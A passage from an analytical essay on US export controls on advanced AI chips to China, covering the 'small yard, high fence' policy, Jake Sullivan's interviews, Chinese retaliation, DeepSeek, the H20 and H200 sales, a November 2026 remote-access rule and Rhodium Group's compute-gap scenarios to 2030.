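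This growth may have been predictable. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, argues that narrow controls rarely stay narrow. It studies CoCom, a committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until 1994. American officials had wanted CoCom's list to be selective too, but it grew, and the paper gives three reasons why.

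One was that officials could not keep the civilian economy apart from the military. In the 1970s they shifted their focus from finished products to the know-how for making them, which is useful to almost everyone. A 1976 Pentagon report argued that even commercial computers should be controlled, because using them improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Presidents also tightened controls to punish Moscow, for example after the invasion of Afghanistan. And members of Congress publicised embarrassing sales, so officials leaned towards restriction. In the 1980s the Defense Department was still restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop, much like the goods Gates remembered from Radio Shack.

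All three pressures exist today. China has a policy of civil-military fusion. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US government blacklisted six Chinese aerospace firms. Republicans in Congress accused Biden of leaving loopholes. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard", and blamed the Defense Department and other agencies for pushing it outward.

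Their history also contains a counterexample, CoCom in the 1960s, which worked reasonably well after its members had settled on a narrow embargo. The members negotiated the lists together, so reluctant allies could restrain Washington. Allies had less power to do this with the October 2022 rule, which the United States wrote largely by itself and applied to foreign factories. Lind and Mastanduno's warning about enforcement seems sound in any case. A bigger yard tends to lower the fence, because a longer list means more licences to review and gives more foreign companies a reason to resist.

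### A higher fence or a wider break

Sullivan accepts that the yard changed and attributes this to large language models. That is a reasonable defence of some of the growth, since a government should revise its list when it learns that a technology is more powerful than it thought. But it can't explain all of the growth, because his team was already convinced of AI's importance before ChatGPT, and the A800 fell outside the controls because of how BIS wrote the limit, which had little to do with new discoveries about AI.

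A 2026 reply to Triolo, also published by the Asia Society, argues that the yard is not too large but the fence is too low. It cites an American indictment over $2.5 billion of trade involving the server maker Supermicro as evidence that smugglers could defeat the controls by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. The reply recommends checking the location of exported chips, as a bill before Congress would require. If the United States could confirm that chips sold to Abu Dhabi had stayed there, it could safely relax the licence rules for other countries. Checking location is a good answer to the Diffusion Rule's problem of resale, but it does not help much with Triolo's objections to the controls on memory and older equipment, where the dispute is over whether to control the goods at all.

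Oren Cass, head of the conservative think tank American Compass, made the opposite objection in 2023. Responding to Sullivan's speech in a collection of reactions published by Brookings, he wrote that a small yard was not enough and that "decoupling is essential". He argued that even if China disarmed tomorrow, its state-backed companies would distort American markets, and American executives would flatter the Communist Party to protect their profits.

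Cass rejects the military test itself, so moving the boundary would not satisfy him. His argument also concerns Chinese imports and American investment more than chip exports, and a high fence around GPUs would do little about either. Laskai and Sacks had already given the main reply in 2018, which is that cutting ties would deprive American companies of customers, talent and research, and leave the field to Chinese competitors. Sullivan's position is between these two. He rejects a return to the Cold War, when rivals traded almost no technology, but wants much tighter controls than American chip companies had been used to.

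### Do the two phrases conflict?

In principle, seeking "as large of a lead as possible" doesn't have to conflict with keeping the yard small. A government could try to stay as far ahead as possible in jet engines and sell everything else freely.

AI chips are a harder case because, as Labenz objected, AI is useful for nearly everything. Emily Kilcrease, a trade specialist at the think tank CNAS, said in a speech in Australia that Washington itself says the technologies in the yard will be fundamental to future prosperity, so "this yard is not so small after all". Even a list with one entry can be very broad if that entry is something like computing.

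Kilcrease also recalled that "small yard, high fence" originally went with staying one or two generations ahead. A sliding scale keeps the yard small automatically because old products become legal to sell as new ones arrive, much as Gates had wanted. Under a fixed threshold, restricted products stay restricted. In the earlier illustration, the fixed threshold bars the rival from the newest two generations at the start and from the newest six after eight years, while the sliding scale still bars only two. Under the fixed threshold, the list still has a single entry for advanced chips, but that entry covers much more of what ordinary customers want.

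In a Wire China interview published in March 2026, the journalist Bob Davis told Sullivan that a small yard "seems quite different" from the largest possible lead, and asked how he defined it. Davis had already contrasted the September 2022 phrase with the Brookings speech in 2023, when he called the breadth of the administration's ambitions "astonishing".

Sullivan treated the large lead and the small yard as parts of one policy. He said the yard held a few technologies with serious national security uses. The lead he had in mind was mainly in compute, which would help the United States stay ahead in AI. He wanted to keep only a small number of chips from China, not to create "a broad-based technology denial regime".

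That makes the phrases compatible, but it changes both a little. The yard was never just a small number of chips, because it also contains the tools for making them, as Sullivan said earlier in the same answer. And he now spoke of "a significant lead" in compute, a more modest aim than the largest possible lead. Officials can decide at some point that they have restricted enough for a significant lead, but if they want the largest possible one, they will usually find another input worth restricting, as they did with high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

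## How China responded and what became of the US lead

Chinese officials have never accepted that the controls cover only a "small yard" of technologies. In March 2023, President Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Sullivan responded to the Chinese charge of a "technology blockade" in his speech at Brookings later that year, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese officials also call the controls containment and suppression.

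Beijing still makes this complaint. On 17 November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the latest American chip rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said Washington had overstretched the idea of national security and was suppressing China's high-tech industries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

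"Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's law to companies in another, and the October 2022 rule does that when it requires a Taiwanese fab to get an American licence. "Blockade" overstates the controls, since NVIDIA kept designing chips it could legally sell to China, and Chinese companies bought them in large numbers.

### Did restraint limit retaliation?

Sullivan told ChinaTalk that his team had thought about Chinese retaliation before issuing the 2022 controls, and that "small yard, high fence" was partly a way to avoid a massive counterreaction. He told The Wire China that the United States wanted to show that it could escalate but was choosing not to. China would then have a reason to respond cautiously, because a harsh response might bring the restrictions that Washington had held back.

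He supports this by comparing 2023 with 2025. In July 2023, nine months after the chip rule, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and infrared optics. China dominates the supply of both, but Sullivan called the effect "quite manageable". In 2025, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China restricted rare earths, a group of metals needed for the strong magnets in cars and weapons. Trump soon backed down. Sullivan blames the tariffs, "a giant club right out of the gate", which he says made Beijing feel it had to hit back just as hard.

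This fits Sullivan's theory but cannot prove it, because there are only two cases and they differ in much more than American restraint. A tariff on nearly everything China sells to the United States threatens far more Chinese jobs than a limit on a few chips does, so a harsher response was likely anyway. China was also better prepared by 2025, because it had introduced new licensing regulations for goods with military uses in December 2024. The timing also fits his account less well than he suggests. China announced its first rare earth restrictions of 2025 on 4 April, two days after Trump announced a large tariff increase but before the rate reached 145 percent.

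Some of China's retaliation followed export controls rather than tariffs. The Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and the next day China banned gallium and germanium sales to the United States. In October 2025, China announced much wider rare earth controls shortly after Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Both governments suspended the October measures after Trump and Xi met later that month. Perhaps bigger American restrictions bring bigger Chinese retaliation, as Sullivan's theory would predict. If so, Biden's expansion of the yard was already weakening the protection that a small yard was supposed to give.

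The theory also depended on China not cutting off rare earths, its strongest leverage. Sullivan admits that his administration knew about this vulnerability and did not move fast enough to address it. He told ChinaTalk that when the United States and its allies invested in other suppliers, China responded by driving down prices or pushing a processing plant out of business. If Beijing had cut off rare earths in October 2022, he said, he would have told officials to "drop everything" and find other supplies. Because the United States depended on Chinese rare earths, it had to show some restraint whether or not it meant to send a signal.

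China's responses in 2026 have been fairly limited. In June, it barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies, including the owner of the only active US rare earth mine, after the Pentagon blacklisted more Chinese firms. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic. In August, China tightened its controls on drones and their components and put six US entities on a countermeasures list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). By then, each government had seen how much damage the other could do. That explains the limited responses at least as well as American restraint does.

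### The oil embargo comparison

In an interview with Sullivan, Labenz raised a worse possibility than a trade dispute. After the United States cut off Japan's oil, Japan's leaders concluded that they had limited time to act and attacked Pearl Harbor. If chips are the new oil, as people often say, China's leaders might feel they are in a similar position.

Sullivan replied that people who make this argument also tend to say the controls don't work, and he sees a tension between the two claims. He thinks China largely believes its own claim that it will make plenty of good chips, so it doesn't feel cornered. He also considers a ban on the best chips and tools much narrower than an oil embargo. He added that China has its own export controls, and nobody expects them to drive the United States to attack China.

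The first reply doesn't answer Labenz, who expects the controls to work for a few years and is less sure about the longer term. Those few years are when a country might feel pressure to act. Sullivan's point that the controls are narrow is stronger, because China's armed forces can operate without the newest GPUs, whereas Japan's navy could not sail without oil. But this difference shrinks if AI becomes as decisive as Sullivan thinks it might.

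Sullivan argues that competition can coexist with talks. In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told The Wire China that this "super obvious statement" still took a year to negotiate.

The talks have continued under Trump. In September 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, as Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)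 reports. Sullivan is right that chip controls don't rule out diplomacy, though the agreements so far require little of either side.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and said it had trained V3 on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips for about $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments or salaries.

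DeepSeek had nearly caught up with relatively few chips, perhaps because scarcity had forced its engineers to be efficient, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Sullivan draws the opposite lesson. He told The Wire China that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, would name the shortage of compute as the main thing holding him back. Liang had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

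DeepSeek's methods were efficient, but an efficient developer also gets more out of every extra chip, so both lessons can be true. R1 is a poor test of what Sullivan wanted the controls to do, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 that, like the A800, complied with the first rule, and NVIDIA could legally sell it to China until October 2023. So R1 is better evidence of the gap in the first rule than of what a Chinese company can do without good American chips.

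### The gap in compute and the gap in models

Sullivan told The Wire China that the controls were working because they gave the United States a huge advantage in compute. He said the story of whether this would become an advantage in AI was "yet to be fully written". A country can be far ahead in chips but only slightly ahead in models, so the two gaps should be measured separately.

The research firm Rhodium Group compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. One scenario in its *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, starts from a roughly sixfold American advantage.

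China's own factories supply part of its compute. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when NVIDIA was selling millions. Output since then has depended heavily on foreign chipmaking machines. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, told Sullivan that sales of this equipment to China had doubled several times. Sullivan acknowledged that China got more equipment because his administration negotiated with allies when it could have forced them to stop selling. Companies also stockpiled machines before restrictions took effect. Sullivan still thinks coercing allies would have done more harm in the long run, but says he can't prove it.

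Other chips reach China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending to China. This is partly because Taiwan lists the next country a server goes to, while China lists the country that made it, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged about $350,000 to $450,000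 each, far too much for ordinary ones. Those prices are hard to explain without AI chips, though the total number of chips is much less certain.

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news analysis published in late November, Ahmed (2026) writes that Chinese models trail US models by up to nine months. Ahmed cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

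A lag of nine months is roughly what one would expect from a sixfold gap in compute. By the same arithmetic as before, the gap takes a year to close if better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold each year, and about eight months if they cut it sixteenfold. The match may be partly coincidence, because Chinese developers also catch up through distillation and American companies have unreleased models. The lag also doesn't measure how many people each country's companies can serve.

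### Did the controls push China towards self-reliance?

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips, and that the United States could have kept China dependent on American ones. Sullivan replies that China had already chosen self-reliance.

The history mostly supports him. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. When the Trump administration again allowed NVIDIA to sell its H20 chip to China in 2025, the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests that they were not content to depend on American chips.

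But the controls may still have made China move faster. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy a Huawei AI chip, because NVIDIA's were better and easy to get. The controls removed NVIDIA's best chips from the Chinese market and so gave Huawei more customers, whose orders help pay for better chips. How much this matters depends on how long China needs to catch up in manufacturing. Labenz thought five years might be enough for a country that can put up a hospital in eight days, though he wasn't sure. If he is right, the controls have given the United States a fairly short lead.

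### From the H20 to the H200

Sullivan had expected Trump to keep tightening the controls, and for a few months he did. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for China after BIS rewrote its test in October 2023. In April 2025, the Trump administration barred NVIDIA from selling the chip there without a licence. In July, the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August, NVIDIA agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the decision to allow the sales clashed with the administration's own AI Action Plan, which called for denying China high-end compute.

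In December 2025, Trump announced that NVIDIA could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. Sullivan told The Wire China that this chip "should be inside the yard". He thought the United States was solving China's compute shortage for it.

The new policy sounds a bit like the old sliding scale. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended the H20 sales by saying that the aim was to keep China using American technology and that the H20 was NVIDIA's fourth-best chip. The second argument is sliding-scale reasoning, because it counts how many steps a chip is behind the best one. But Trump shortened the distance to a single generation.

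The gap also depends on whether the limit rises as NVIDIA releases new chips. Under a sliding scale, China would get Blackwell, the generation after the H200, once Blackwell's successor, Rubin, was established. If the United States keeps the limit at the H200, it will only have raised a fixed threshold, and the gap will start growing again. Trump excluded both Blackwell and Rubin from the deal but did not say for how long.

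### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. It can rent NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and send its work over the internet. This was legal because the chips never entered China. In August 2026, BIS was studying the practice after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to it, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

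BIS filed a rule against it on 16 November, and the rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump and Xi agreed in September to use for AI, according to the White House.)

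According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, on the same scale on which the A100 scores 4,992. About 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s would reach the limit. The H800s that DeepSeek said it used for V3 would total well over twice the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading its work across linked sites. Operators already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

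The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The government has replaced a plan covering most of the world with restrictions on a few countries, which is closer to the purpose Sullivan gave for the "small yard".

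The change came during a scandal over the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, the department had reportedly paused an investigation of the company after NVIDIA's top lawyer contacted BIS. Huang resigned in November but was back by 4 December. BIS announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule.

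NVIDIA soon told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report that Nanos and colleagues cite. They also point out that the controls still allow a Chinese company to build a data centre inside the United States and use it from China.

### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group's scenarios test where this could lead. In the first, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American AI compute, but only through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on renting and smuggling strictly and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China manages to expand its own chip production. The figures show how many times more compute the United States would have:

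| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Strict enforcement widens the gap in both cases, but it helps much more if China's factories struggle. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold a year, widening the gap from 5 to 17 times in that case adds about eight months to the lead, compared with about three months for the increase from 3 to 5 times in the other.

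The table also shows why the argument over self-reliance matters. If Huang is right that strict controls would make China expand its production quickly, while managed access would keep it slow, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have given up the revenue without widening the gap. If Sullivan is right that China will build as fast as it can under either policy, strict enforcement always leaves the United States further ahead.

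Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, who wrote the Rhodium report, say the value of the lead depends on what happens when AI systems can build their own successors without human help. Anthropic and others who want tighter controls think this could give the leader a decisive advantage within months. They also argue that the United States can slow down for safety only if China does too. Huang's side expects more ordinary progress, in which case a lead of a few months would matter less.

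Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. One reason is that Washington worries about Chinese retaliation, which the small yard was supposed to keep manageable.
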